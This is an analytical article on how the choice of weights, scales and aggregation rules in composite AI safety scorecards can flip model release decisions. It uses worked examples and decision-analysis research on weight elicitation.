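# How sensitive deployment decisions are to the weights in composite safety scorecards

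## What a composite safety scorecard is and where weights enter a release decision

A composite safety scorecard combines the results of many separate tests of an AI model into one score or rating. A developer, regulator or outside reviewer can use that score to help decide whether to release the model. Statisticians have long built similar scores for countries, called composite indicators, which merge several measures of something like competitiveness or sustainability into one figure. Both need weights, which set how much each measure counts in the total and normally sum to 1. Some builders calculate weights from the data and others poll experts, but the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes weights as "essentially value judgements" whichever method is used. People with different values will pick different weights, and the question is how often that would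 change the release decision.

Weights matter most when a model's scores vary widely across tests and its composite score is near the release threshold. A model that scores 70 out of 100 on every test gets a composite of 70 under any weights. If it scores 95 on one test and 30 on another, the composite can fall anywhere between the two, depending on the weights. If the release threshold is also in that range, whoever picks the weights can decide whether the model passes. Testers can also change the composite by running the tests differently, because this can change the individual scores.

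The leading developers publish release frameworks, which are policies on how they assess severe risks and decide on deployment. They do not publish a single weighted sum as their release rule. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve such policies and finds that they usually set a separate threshold for each area of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* did include a Scorecard, but OpenAI used it to give each category its own risk level.

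A release decision can depend on weights that nobody has written down. Deciding whether strong safeguards make up for a dangerous ability, and how strong they must be, is a weighting judgment. In late November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the release of its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against hacking (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That is a threshold of a sort, but outsiders can't tell from it how much progress on one safeguard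 would make up for a shortfall on another. Any analysis of how weights affect release decisions therefore has to cover unstated weights too.

### Five steps from test results to a decision

A developer scoring a new model first chooses criteria, the separate things the scorecard will measure, such as biological-weapons assistance or resistance to misuse. This choice already affects the weights, because anything the developer leaves out gets a weight of zero and anything it measures several times gets more weight than it appears to. Most composite indicators use equal weights, which the OECD points out is still a form of weighting. For example, in a plain average of three biology tests and one cyber test, biology gets 75 percent of the weight.

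Tests that rise and fall together can cause a subtler form of double counting, since two tests of one underlying ability give that ability the sum of their weights. AI testing is probably prone to this. For comparing new models with older ones, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, favours tests that correlate strongly with broader capabilities (*Frontier Capability Assessments*, 2025). Several such tests in one composite would count general ability several times. Correlation alone doesn't prove double counting, though. The OECD gives the example of two business indicators, internet use and having a website, which correlate at 0.88 but may measure different things.

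Layers in a scorecard can also obscure how much an item counts toward the total. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of an outside assessment that grades AI companies rather than models, lists its weights at every level. Risk identification counts for 25 percent of the whole. The search for unknown risks makes up 20 percent of risk identification, a company's internal search makes up 70 percent of the search for unknown risks, and adequate methodology makes up 70 percent of the internal search. The methodology of the internal search is therefore worth about 2.5 percent of the whole, but readers have to multiply the four weights to find this because the table doesn't list it.

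The next step is measurement, which uses three main kinds of safety test. Dangerous-capability tests measure what harm a model could help someone do. In one, the model has to troubleshoot faulty laboratory protocols, since a lack of practical lab skill is one of the things that stops novices from making biological weapons. Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections hold by counting how many harmful questions it refuses. Behaviour tests examine what the model tends to do, such as whether it is honest. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, drawn from a report on the third quarter of 2025, includes results of all three kinds. Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols. Only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the time on one set of harmful biology questions. On a test of honesty, 30 percent of models scored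 below 50 out of 100.

A refusal is the right answer in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it can make a capable model look incapable. The Frontier Model Forum therefore lists using low-refusal versions of a model for capability testing among its good practices. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) similarly objects that results recorded only as "refused" or "answered" do not distinguish a safe model from one that was over-cautious, incapable or confused about the instruction. Weighting the results afterwards cannot recover that information.

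The developer then converts each result into a criterion score on a common scale, here 0 to 100, with higher meaning safer. Suppose the model solved 70 percent of the protocol problems, refused 90 percent of the harmful questions and answered honestly 80 percent of the time. The refusal and honesty results become scores of 90 and 80. The protocol result has to be reversed, because skill with dangerous protocols is useful to an attacker. The simplest way is to subtract it from 100, which gives a score of 30.

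That subtraction treats equal gains in ability as equally bad, which may well be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum describes the practice of using human expert performance as the reference point, on the assumption that risk becomes unacceptable only as the model nears that level. If so, a rise from 10 to 20 percent of problems solved hardly matters compared with a rise past the expert level.

The end points of the scale also matter. If the safeguard scale runs from no refusals to complete refusal, a drop of ten percentage points in the refusal rate lowers the safeguard score by ten points. If the developer instead sets zero at refusing half the questions, the same drop lowers the score by twenty, so safeguards count double even though their weight is unchanged. This is why specialists in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria at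 once, tie weights to the scale. UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), warns against weighting by importance alone. In its example, a family buying a car cares a great deal about safety but should give it a low weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, because safety then does little to separate them.

Combining the scores is the step that people usually have in mind when they talk about weights. In the most common method the composite is a weighted average,

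composite = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is a criterion score and each w its weight. This is a compensatory rule: a good score on one criterion can offset a bad one on another. A weight in such a formula is a rate of exchange. If biology has twice the weight of honesty, one point of biological safety buys back two points of honesty, and the OECD notes that this sits badly with the way people think about weights, as measures of importance. Multiplying the scores instead (a weighted geometric mean) makes it harder to buy back a very low score, though still possible.

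Under a veto rule, by contrast, a bad enough score on any one criterion blocks release, whatever the other scores are, so the weights have no effect on the decision for any model that triggers the veto. The two rules can also be used in sequence. Under the UK guidance, analysts first reject any option with a red rating on a critical factor, then use weights to rank the remaining options only if there is no clear winner.

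People disagree about whether a safety scorecard should be compensatory, since safeguards exist to make dangerous capabilities tolerable. Concordia AI gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a Risk Index. The GPT and Claude families include some of the strongest performers on its biology tests, yet their Risk Indices stay low in every domain. They are also the only families that scored consistently above 80 against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Good safeguards seem to be offsetting high capability in these models. That is reasonable as long as the safeguards hold, but if someone steals a model and removes them, the low index no longer describes the risk.

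Last, the developer compares the composite with a threshold, the lowest score at which it will release the model. The distance between the two is the decision margin. The model above averages about 67 with equal weights, which clears a threshold of 60. If biology gets half the weight, the model scores 57.5 and the developer doesn't release it. A veto on any biology score below 40 would have blocked release under both sets of weights.

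Developers' own thresholds are more layered. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) separates the level of capability at which a model needs extra safeguards from the level of risk that is acceptable once those safeguards are in place. In its report on capability testing, the Forum accepts modest rises in test results when a model is far from a threshold of concern, because even a large measurement error would not bring it close. Near the threshold, the Forum considers this reasoning less reliable and wants deeper testing. By the same logic, a developer could reasonably spend little time arguing over weights when a model's score is far from the threshold.

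### Two meanings of elicitation

In decision analysis, weight elicitation means asking people for judgments from which an analyst calculates weights. I use the full name because "elicitation" has an unrelated meaning in the other field that bears on this subject. In the version described in the UK government guidance, a group of experts and stakeholders picks the criterion on which the gap between the worst and best option matters most and gives it 100. The group then compares the gap on every other criterion with that one, so a gap that matters half as much gets 50.

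Capability elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. METR found commitments to it in seven of the twelve policies. OpenAI treats the result of any one round as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

Poor weight elicitation misrepresents what people value and can push the composite up or down. Poor capability elicitation tends to make the safety score too high, because testers miss abilities that the model has and the capability result comes out too low.

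### Ranking models and passing one model

A release decision compares one model with a fixed threshold, whereas most research on weights is about which of several options ranks first. Specialists call the fixed-threshold problem sorting. *Multiple Criteria Sorting models and methods. Part I* (Belahcène, Mousseau and colleagues, 2022), a survey of sorting methods, describes how it differs from ranking. The top option in a ranking may still be poor, because a ranking only compares the options with each other. Sorting can judge each option against a fixed standard, as when a university passes or fails each student on their marks, regardless of how the others did.

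New weights can change a ranking without changing any decision. In a worked example in the UK guidance, a modest change of weights moves Option A from 85 points to 82.5 and Option C from 78.5 to 83, so the two swap first and second place. With a pass mark of 75, no option's result would have changed. Option D drops from 32.5 to 27 and stays third, but with a pass mark of 30 it would have gone from pass to fail. A study that finds rankings barely change under new weights is therefore weak evidence that release decisions would stay the same, and frequent changes in rank don't show that any model would cross the release threshold.

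Scaling also makes it harder to carry results over from comparisons of several options to a decision about one model. The UK method gives the best option on each criterion 100 and the worst 0, so adding an option can change the other options' scores. A developer with one model and a fixed threshold needs fixed end points. Sometimes the developer compares the new model with an earlier one that serves as the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments that clear a new model because it is less capable than one already judged safe.

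Asking people for weights is also harder in this setting. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, argues against asking decision-makers how important each criterion is, because the same weights mean different things in different rules. In a weighted average, they set how much of a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another, while in some sorting rules they work more like votes, and an option passes if the criteria on which it meets the minimum standard have enough combined weight. She proposes describing cases and asking whether each should pass. Belahcène and colleagues also favour questions about cases, but in 2022 they knew of no published formal method of this direct kind for sorting. Ersek Uyanık's thesis provides one for a simple rule with two categories and no vetoes, and she says the number and difficulty of the questions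 are the main obstacle to using it on real decisions.

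## The mathematics of when a change of weights reverses a decision

Decision analysts call the weighted average an additive value model. They write V for the composite and vᵢ for the score on criterion i:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

No weight is negative, and the developer releases the model if V is at least T, the threshold.

The additive form is valid only if the way someone trades off some of the criteria doesn't depend on the scores on the others, a condition that *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) calls mutual preferential independence. Safety criteria probably violate it, because strong safeguards are worth a lot in a model that could help someone build a biological weapon and much less in a model that couldn't. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* suggests treating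 it as a warning sign when an analyst asks stakeholders for a score and they reply that "it depends" on another criterion. One solution is to merge the two criteria, for example into the biological risk that remains with the safeguards switched on. A developer who averages the results without doing this is assuming independence, perhaps without realizing it.

A weighted average can't fall below the lowest score or rise above the highest. So if every criterion score is at or above the threshold T, the model passes under any weights, and if every score is below T, it fails under any weights. Weights can reverse the decision only when some scores are below T and others are at or above it. In that case a reversal is always possible, because the model passes if all the weight is on its highest score and fails if all the weight is on its lowest.

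Nobody would defend weights that extreme, so in practice it matters how far the weights have to move to reverse the decision. In an invented example, the threshold for deployment is 65. The first four scores measure how little danger the model poses in biology, hacking, acting outside human control and manipulating people, and the fifth measures how well its safeguards hold.

| Criterion | Score | Equal weights | Biology-heavy weights |
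|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Cyber | 60 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Autonomy | 80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Manipulation | 85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Safeguards | 70 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Composite | | 68 | 61.75 |
| Decision | | Release | Hold |

Both sets of weights look reasonable, and they give opposite decisions.

### How far the weights have to move

If the developer moves weight d from criterion i to criterion j, the composite changes by d(vⱼ − vᵢ). Moving weight from manipulation (85) to biology (45) therefore lowers it by 40 points per unit of weight. The decision margin under equal weights is 3 points, so a transfer of 3/40 = 0.075 lowers the composite to 65, and the model still passes. Any larger transfer, which would put biology's weight above 0.275 and manipulation's below 0.125, stops the release.

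Other transfers must be larger to reverse the decision, because the gap between the scores is smaller. Taking the weight from autonomy instead of manipulation requires a transfer of just over 0.086, and taking it from safeguards requires just over 0.12. Some transfers can't reverse the decision. For example, if the developer gives all of the safeguards weight to cyber, the composite only drops to 66.

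The same arithmetic gives a quick check for any scorecard. The least weight that has to change hands is

(V − T) / (highest score − lowest score).

For a model with a margin of 20 points and the same 40-point spread, at least half of the total weight would have to move to reverse the decision. The shift could have to be larger, since the highest-scoring criterion may hold less than half of the weight.

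Real disagreements usually involve several weights, which makes reversal easier than the 0.075 suggests. Raising the biology and cyber weights by 0.05 each and lowering the autonomy and manipulation weights by 0.05 each again brings the composite to exactly 65, eliminating the margin. No weight changes by more than a quarter of its starting value.

Analysts can also search for the nearest set of weights that changes the answer. *Sensitivity Analysis of Additive Multiattribute Value Models* (Barron and Schmidt, 1988) gives two procedures for finding the closest weights at which two options tie, or at which the second beats the first by a chosen amount. One starts from equal weights and the other, which uses least squares, starts from any weights. *Novel types of sensitivity analysis for additive multiple criteria decision making methods* (1995) shows how to find the smallest change of weights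 that would put a given option first. These methods compare options, but they also work for a threshold T if the analyst treats it as an option that scores T on every criterion, since its composite is then T under any weights. For the example, least squares gives weights of about 0.267 for biology, 0.223 for cyber, 0.165 for autonomy, 0.150 for manipulation and 0.194 for safeguards. These weights are hard to distinguish meaningfully from equal weights, and they put the composite exactly at the threshold.

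A more common check changes one weight at a time and scales the others to keep the total unchanged. In the example, the developer would hold the model if biology's weight rose above 0.304, if cyber's rose above 0.5, or if manipulation's fell below 0.059. No change to the weight of autonomy or safeguards alone would reverse the decision. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues, 1998) describes work that uses such single changes to find the most critical criterion, which here is biology. The check is useful for that purpose but makes the decision look less sensitive to the weights than it is. A single weight must be wrong by at least 0.10 to reverse the decision, but errors of 0.05 in four weights are enough.

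Agreement on which criteria matter most doesn't settle the decision either. Suppose everyone ranks the criteria, from most to least weight, as biology, cyber, safeguards, autonomy and manipulation, with ties allowed. The composite can still range from 45, with all the weight on biology, to 68, with equal weights. The algebra shows how close the current weights are to ones that would reverse the decision, while simulations with random weights estimate how common such reversing weights are.

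### Weights depend on the scale

Under the biology-heavy weights, one biology point makes up for 3.5 manipulation points, since 0.35 divided by 0.10 is 3.5. The equivalent trade-off in raw test results depends on which results the developer set as 0 and 100. If a test with weight w is scaled from a worst result L to a best result H, each unit of the raw result adds 100w/(H − L) to the composite.

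Suppose the safeguards score of 70 means that the model refused 70 percent of harmful requests, and the developer then raises the zero point of the scale to a 50 percent refusal rate. The model's safeguards score drops to 40 and its composite under equal weights drops to 62, so it fails even though neither its behavior nor the weights have changed.

The developer may have meant to be stricter. If not, the weights have to change along with the scale. As *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* puts the rule, a criterion with a greater range of outcomes should have a greater weight, other things being equal. In the example the range has halved, so the developer should halve the safeguards weight relative to the others, which makes it about 0.111 against 0.222 for each of the other four. (In experiments, people rarely adjust their weights enough.)

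Even then, the composite is 64.4 and the model still fails. The threshold also has to drop, to about 61.1. Analysts who rank options can skip this second correction, because a new zero point lowers every option's score by the same amount and doesn't change their order. But skipping it can reverse a decision that depends on a fixed threshold.

Scaling scores against rival models causes a worse problem, because a competitor can change the decision by withdrawing its product. Suppose the worst model in the comparison refuses 50 percent of harmful requests and the best refuses 90 percent, and the developer scores these rates as 0 and 100. The example model, at 70 percent, scores 50 on safeguards. Its composite under equal weights is 64, and the developer holds it. If the best rival is then withdrawn and the next best refuses 75 percent, the same model scores 80 on safeguards, its composite rises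 to 70, and the developer releases it.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) uses three cars to show how this kind of scaling inflates small differences. The cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7. When the prices are scaled against each other, the cheapest car gets 10 out of 10 for price and the most expensive gets 0. The cheapest wins overall, although it beats neither of the others on anything except price. Monat then fixes the end points at $12,000 and $20,000, prices that the buyer would consider excellent and terrible. The price scores become 5.125, 5 and 4.875, and the most expensive car wins. This second calculation also adjusts the weights slightly, but the result is the same with the original weights.

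Fixed end points avoid this problem, but somebody still has to choose them. When Monat asked 42 people to set end points for a set of cars costing about $23,000, the price they thought deserved a zero ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If scales ending at those two prices both start at the average "excellent" price of about $18,000, a dollar counts roughly ten times as much on the narrower one. A weight on a fixed scale is still a rate of exchange, and it needs to grow if the scale gets wider. The algebra therefore doesn't support Monat's argument that people can safely weight by plain importance once the end points are fixed.

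Adding a near-copy of an option can also reverse a result. Triantaphyllou and colleagues retell an example by Belton and Gear that uses the analytic hierarchy process, a method in which the options' scores on each criterion add up to 1. With three options, the second beats the first by 0.47 to 0.45. Adding an exact copy of the second puts the first ahead by 0.37 to 0.29, because the two copies split the points that one of them used to get. Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score on that criterion instead. Thomas Saaty, who devised the method, objected in 1990 that identical options don't belong in a comparison. But in 1989 Triantaphyllou and a colleague had found similar contradictions with options that weren't identical, under both the original method and Belton and Gear's version. AI developers often release several versions of one model, so any scorecard that scored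 models relative to each other would regularly include near-copies.

### Nominal weight and actual influence

The stated, or nominal, weights are a poor guide to which criteria tend to separate the models that pass from those that fail, across all the models a developer tests. If every model scores between 83 and 87 on manipulation and between 20 and 80 on biology, then under equal weights manipulation can change the composite by up to 0.8 points and biology by up to 12.

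Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure influence as the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold a criterion fixed:

Sᵢ = Var(E[V | vᵢ]) / Var(V).

When a composite rises linearly with a criterion, the criterion's share of the composite's variance is the squared correlation between the two. In the paper's example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, publications account for 78 percent of the variance in the final score. The paper prints 1.6 percent for each of the others, which must be an error, because its formula gives 11 percent and the three shares have to add up to 100.

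Standardising the dean's three measures to have the same variance doesn't fix the problem if teaching and administration are correlated. With a correlation of 0.7, those two each have an influence of 0.66, while publications have only 0.23. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching has nearly three times the influence of publications even though the weights are equal.

Such gaps also appear in published indices. *Weights and Importance in Composite Indicators* says that weights are usually meant to reflect importance. Yet the 2009 Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of health, education and income, gave life expectancy three times the weight of school enrolment, while Paruolo and colleagues put their influence at 0.80 and 0.81. The index's four measures correlate strongly, so they rank countries in roughly the same order and the weights are "little more than cosmetic".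 In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same weight of 2/7, but holding one fixed would remove about two thirds of the variance in the index, while holding the other fixed would remove less than a tenth. Paruolo and colleagues attribute this difference to negative correlations, as countries that did well on some components tended to do badly on others.

Changing the weights often can't fix this. The same researchers calculated the weights that would give each component its declared importance in five indices. Four of the five needed negative weights, which no safety scorecard could use because a better result on some component would lower the total. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where the two equally weighted components would need weights of 0.16 and 0.41 to have equal influence.

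None of this changes the reversal condition for a single model, because influence is a property of a group of models and V depends only on the one model's scores and the weights. If a new model scores 45 on biology and 85 on manipulation, a change of weights can still reverse the decision, even when the two scores are strongly correlated across models, though strong correlations make such models rarer.

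When component scores are negatively correlated, more decisions are sensitive to the weights. Capable models may score badly on dangerous capabilities and well on safeguards, as Concordia AI's results for the GPT and Claude families suggest. The two scores partly cancel in the average, so the composites cluster in the middle. If the threshold is also in the middle, many models will have composites close to it and component scores far apart, so a change of weights can easily reverse the decision.

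A theorem by Wainer holds that, under certain conditions, equal weights do nearly as well as the best ones. Stillwell and Edwards argued that removing dominated options, those that some rival matches or beats on every criterion, makes the choice sensitive to weights, because each remaining option has some advantage over the others. Thresholds have a similar effect. Models that clear the threshold on every criterion, or miss it on every criterion, need no debate, so people argue about the models with mixed results, where the weights can change the decision.

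### Averages, minimums and vetoes

*Step 6* (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), from a European Commission Joint Research Centre course on building composite indicators, warns against averaging measures that don't correlate well enough, and gives 0.4 to 0.8 as the range to look for. That advice makes sense for an index of one broad quality, like human development. But a safety scorecard covers separate hazards, and there is no reason to expect resistance to manipulation to rise and fall with biological safety. The course's warning about extreme values fits AI better. Analysts can't remove them from the indicators European regulators use to watch for financial crises, because extreme values are what they are looking for. A very bad score is likewise what a safety scorecard most needs to show, and averaging hides it.

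Changing the rule for combining scores is one response. The weighted geometric mean multiplies them, with the weights as exponents:

G = v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × … × vₙ^wₙ.

The rate of exchange now depends on the scores. Under equal weights, one point of biology at 45 is worth about 1.9 points of manipulation at 85, and more as the biology score falls. A stricter rule takes the lowest criterion score as the composite. A veto can also be added to an average, for example by blocking any model that scores below 50 on some criterion. The last column of the table gives the lowest biology score that still passes under equal weights, with the other four scores unchanged.

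| Rule (threshold 65) | Equal weights | Biology-heavy weights | Lowest passing biology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 68, release | 61.75, hold | 30 |
| Geometric mean | 66.3, release | 60.0, hold | 41 |
| Minimum | 45, hold | 45, hold | None, because cyber is 60 |
| Average with veto at 50 | 68, but hold | 61.75, hold | 50 |

Under the plain average, the model could lose another 15 points on biology and still be deployed. The geometric mean limits this but doesn't make the decision less sensitive to the weights. Its margin here is only 1.3 points, and moving just over 0.032 of weight from manipulation to biology reverses the decision. That is less than half the shift required under the plain average.

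The choice between a weighted average and a product can also change which option wins. Triantaphyllou and colleagues score three options on four criteria, using the same weights under both rules. The weighted average ranks the second option first, with 22 points to the first option's 21.5. The product puts the first option ahead of the second by a ratio of 1.007, mainly because the second scores very low on one criterion.

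The geometric mean gives developers a stronger reason than the plain average does to fix their worst problem. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna take a country that scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. An extra point on either water or sanitation raises the plain average by 5 percent. An extra point on water raises the geometric mean by about 4 percent, and one on sanitation raises it by about 20 percent. The 2010 Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean to make it harder for strength in one dimension to offset weakness in another. According to Paruolo and colleagues, the switch did not change the relative influence of the index's three dimensions, which would also have been balanced under a plain average.

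Vetoes and minimums take weights out of the decision for any model that fails them, but they stop more safe models by mistake. If each of n independent tests wrongly fails a safe model with probability a, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With ten independent tests and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, the chance that at least one stops a safe model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The chance would be lower if the tests tended to raise false alarms on the same models. Ten tests that always agreed would stop a safe model only 5 percent of the time.

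To bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 5 percent, the developer would have to cut the rate on each independent test to about 0.5 percent. Lowering the cut-offs to do this would let through more models that are dangerous. Suppose the measurement error on each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and safe models have true scores of about 58 on every test. A cut-off of 50 then gives the 5 percent false-alarm rate on each test, and a cut-off of about 45.4 gives 0.5 percent. A model with a true biology score of 45 would pass the old cut-off 16 percent of the time and the new one 47 percent of the time.

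Repeating the tests is a better way to reduce wrong decisions than moving the cut-off. Averaging four independent runs of each test halves the random error. With the cut-off back at 50, ten vetoes would stop a safe model about 0.5 percent of the time, and the dangerous model would pass the biology test about 2 percent of the time. But repeats reduce only random error, so they can't make up for poor capability elicitation.

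Averages are less exposed to random error, because errors on different criteria partly cancel. With independent errors of 5 points on each score, a plain average of five criteria has an error of about 2.2 points. A developer who wants this stability and some protection against very bad scores can average the tests within each criterion and apply a veto to each criterion's average. But then the weights within a criterion matter again. A model that scores 30, 70 and 80 on three biology tests averages 60 and passes a veto at 50, even though its score of 30 would have failed the same veto applied to each test.

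A veto also replaces an argument about weights with one about cut-offs. In the five-criterion example, a veto on any score below 50 blocks the release under every set of weights. If the cut-off is 45, biology narrowly passes and the weights decide the outcome. Better measurement can't determine which cut-off is right. Reynolds points out that a stable measure alone doesn't justify a threshold, and that a pass/fail label needs a decision rule with its own justification. For biology, someone has to explain what an attacker could do with a system that scores 45 and why that is too much.

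## Experiments that compare methods of asking people for weights

In the five-criterion example, moving just over 0.075 of the total weight from manipulation to biology stops the release. Changing how an analyst asks people for weights can shift more weight than that. Researchers have measured this effect by using several methods with the same people and comparing their answers.

The table shows how the main methods would work on a safety scorecard. The last column shows which questions make people think about each criterion's range, from the worst result on the scale to the best.

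| Method | What the person does | How the analyst gets weights | Range in the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Rates each criterion separately, from 1 to 5 or 0 to 100 | Divides each rating by the total | Not usually |
| Point allocation | Splits 100 points among the criteria | Divides the points by 100 | Not usually |
| SMART | Gives the least important criterion 10 points and the others more | Divides the points by the total | In newer versions |
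| Swing weighting | Gives the most valuable improvement 100 points and the others less | Divides the points by the total | Yes |
| Trade-off | Adjusts a hypothetical model until it is as acceptable as another | Solves a set of equations | Yes |
| Pairwise comparison | Says which of two criteria matters more, and by how much | Reconciles the ratios | Not usually |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the most and least important criterion from a short list | Analyses how often people pick each | Not in the simplest version |
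| Discrete choice | Chooses between fully described models | Fits a statistical model to the choices | Yes |

Direct rating sets no limit on total points, so someone can call every criterion very important. Point allocation fixes the total, so ten more points for biology means ten fewer for something else. Swing weighting and SMART (the Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique) don't fix the total, but they do fix the first number. In swing weighting, the method in the UK government guidance, the person imagines a model with the worst possible result on every criterion and gives 100 points to the improvement they want most. In SMART, the person starts by giving 10 points to the least important criterion. The starting number matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they see. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*,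 found different degrees of this bias in SMART and swing weighting when students chose a means of transport.

In the trade-off method, an analyst works out the weights from people's comparisons of hypothetical models, without asking how important each criterion is. The analyst describes two models that differ only in their biology and manipulation scores, and the person adjusts one score until they would be equally willing to release either model. Suppose they decide that 40 extra points on biology make up for a drop in the manipulation score from 100 to 0. Then 40 times the biology weight equals 100 times the manipulation weight, so biology has 2.5 times the weight. With five criteria, four of these judgments and the rule that weights sum to 1 give five equations, enough to find all the weights. The analyst needs a sound scale for every criterion before starting, because the equations use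 differences in scores.

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) obtains weights from pairwise comparisons. For each pair of criteria, the person chooses a phrase such as "slightly more important", and each phrase stands for a ratio between 1 and 9. Five criteria need 10 comparisons, and fourteen need 91. The answers are rarely consistent. For example, someone may say that biology matters twice as much as cyber, and cyber twice as much as autonomy. Those answers imply that biology matters four times as much as autonomy, but the same person may say three. The analyst puts the ratios in a matrix and usually takes the weights from its principal eigenvector, which approximately fits all the ratios.

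Best-worst scaling and discrete choice don't ask for numbers at all. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose again and again between two options whose results vary from question to question. A statistical model then estimates how much each result adds to an option's appeal, and a criterion's weight is its share of the total effect:

weight of criterion i = (appeal of best result on i − appeal of worst result on i) / (sum of these differences over all criteria).

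This method requires a large sample and a carefully designed set of choices, which is awkward for a company where a few executives make the decision.

*Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* uses discrete choice and swing weighting because both make people trade criteria off and consider the whole range of results. But swing weighting is rare in practice. *Multicriteria decision analysis in the Italian healthcare context* found it in one of 19 studies, against nine for direct rating and six for AHP. *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to support decision-making during health emergencies* found that AHP was the most common weighting method, used in 38.6 percent of studies. Many published weights may therefore come from questions that did not include the range of results.

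### Two methods on one scorecard

Suppose an executive answers a swing questionnaire and then rates the same five criteria from 1 to 5. The answers are invented, and the release threshold is again 65.

| Criterion | Score | Swing points | Swing weight | Rating | Rating weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 45 | 100 | 0.357 | 5 | 0.227 |
| Cyber | 60 | 70 | 0.250 | 5 | 0.227 |
| Autonomy | 80 | 40 | 0.143 | 4 | 0.182 |
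| Manipulation | 85 | 30 | 0.107 | 4 | 0.182 |
| Safeguards | 70 | 40 | 0.143 | 4 | 0.182 |
| Composite | | | 61.6 | | 66.6 |
| Decision | | | Hold | | Release |

Biology and cyber get the highest weights both times, so the executive hasn't obviously contradicted themselves. But the swing answers make biology more than three times as important as manipulation, while the ratings make it only 1.25 times as important. A five-point scale allows a ratio of 5 to 1 only if someone gives a criterion the lowest rating, and few people would rate a model's ability to manipulate its users "not important". If the executive had rated the last three criteria 3 instead of 4, the composite would have been 64.7 and the developer would have held the model. Probably nobody has a firm view on whether autonomy deserves a 3 or a 4.

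### Five methods and 407 people choosing jobs

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen reported the most useful comparison for this question in a 1997 manuscript, which a journal published in 2001. They recruited 407 people over the internet, mostly students, and asked each to name three jobs they might realistically take and two to five criteria for choosing between them. Participants scored the jobs and then weighted the criteria by five methods in random order: direct weighting (giving any numbers they liked), SMART, swing weighting, trade-off weighting and one of four versions of AHP.

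All five methods ranked the same job first for 69 percent of people and produced the same full ranking for 56 percent. Any two methods agreed on the top job more often than all five did. Direct weighting and swing weighting agreed for 86 percent of people, and AHP with its original scale agreed with each of the other methods for 75 to 82 percent.

A job that is best on every criterion ranks first under any weights, which raises agreement. The experiment also had no pass mark, so it can't show how often a change of method would reverse a release decision.

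The researchers attribute the differences to people answering from a limited set of numbers. In swing weighting, 62 percent of participants used only multiples of ten, and in SMART 44 percent did. Almost everyone kept their answers between 10 and 100 in both methods, although SMART has no upper limit. Someone weighting two criteria might give them 100 and 80, then give 50 to a third if there is one. The ratio of the highest weight to the lowest then rises from 1.25 to 2 just because the list is longer. In the experiment, this ratio averaged 2.8 under SMART for people with two criteria and 6.2 for people with five.

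Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people may be using the numbers only to rank the criteria. If so, the numbers are too crude for a weighted average, which counts a criterion given 100 twice as heavily as one given 50, when the person may only have meant that they ranked first and third.

AHP provided a test of this idea because the researchers gave some participants the usual scale and others a "balanced" one with the same phrases but mostly smaller ratios. For example, "slightly more important" stands for 3 on the usual scale and 1.5 on the balanced one. If people had the ratios in mind, those with the balanced scale should have picked stronger phrases to make up for it. But both groups used the phrases with roughly similar frequency, so the scale largely determined the weights. On average, the most important criterion had about 3.8 times the weight of the second most important on the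 usual scale and about 2.3 times on the balanced one. In direct weighting, swing weighting and trade-off, the ratio was only about 1.2 to 1.6.

On the safety scorecard, the choice between these scales can decide whether the model is released. Suppose someone says that biology and cyber are each slightly more important than each of the other three criteria, and sees no other differences. The usual scale turns these judgments into a third of the weight each for biology and cyber, and the model fails with a score of 61.1. The balanced scale turns the same judgments into a quarter each, and the model passes with a score of 65.4.

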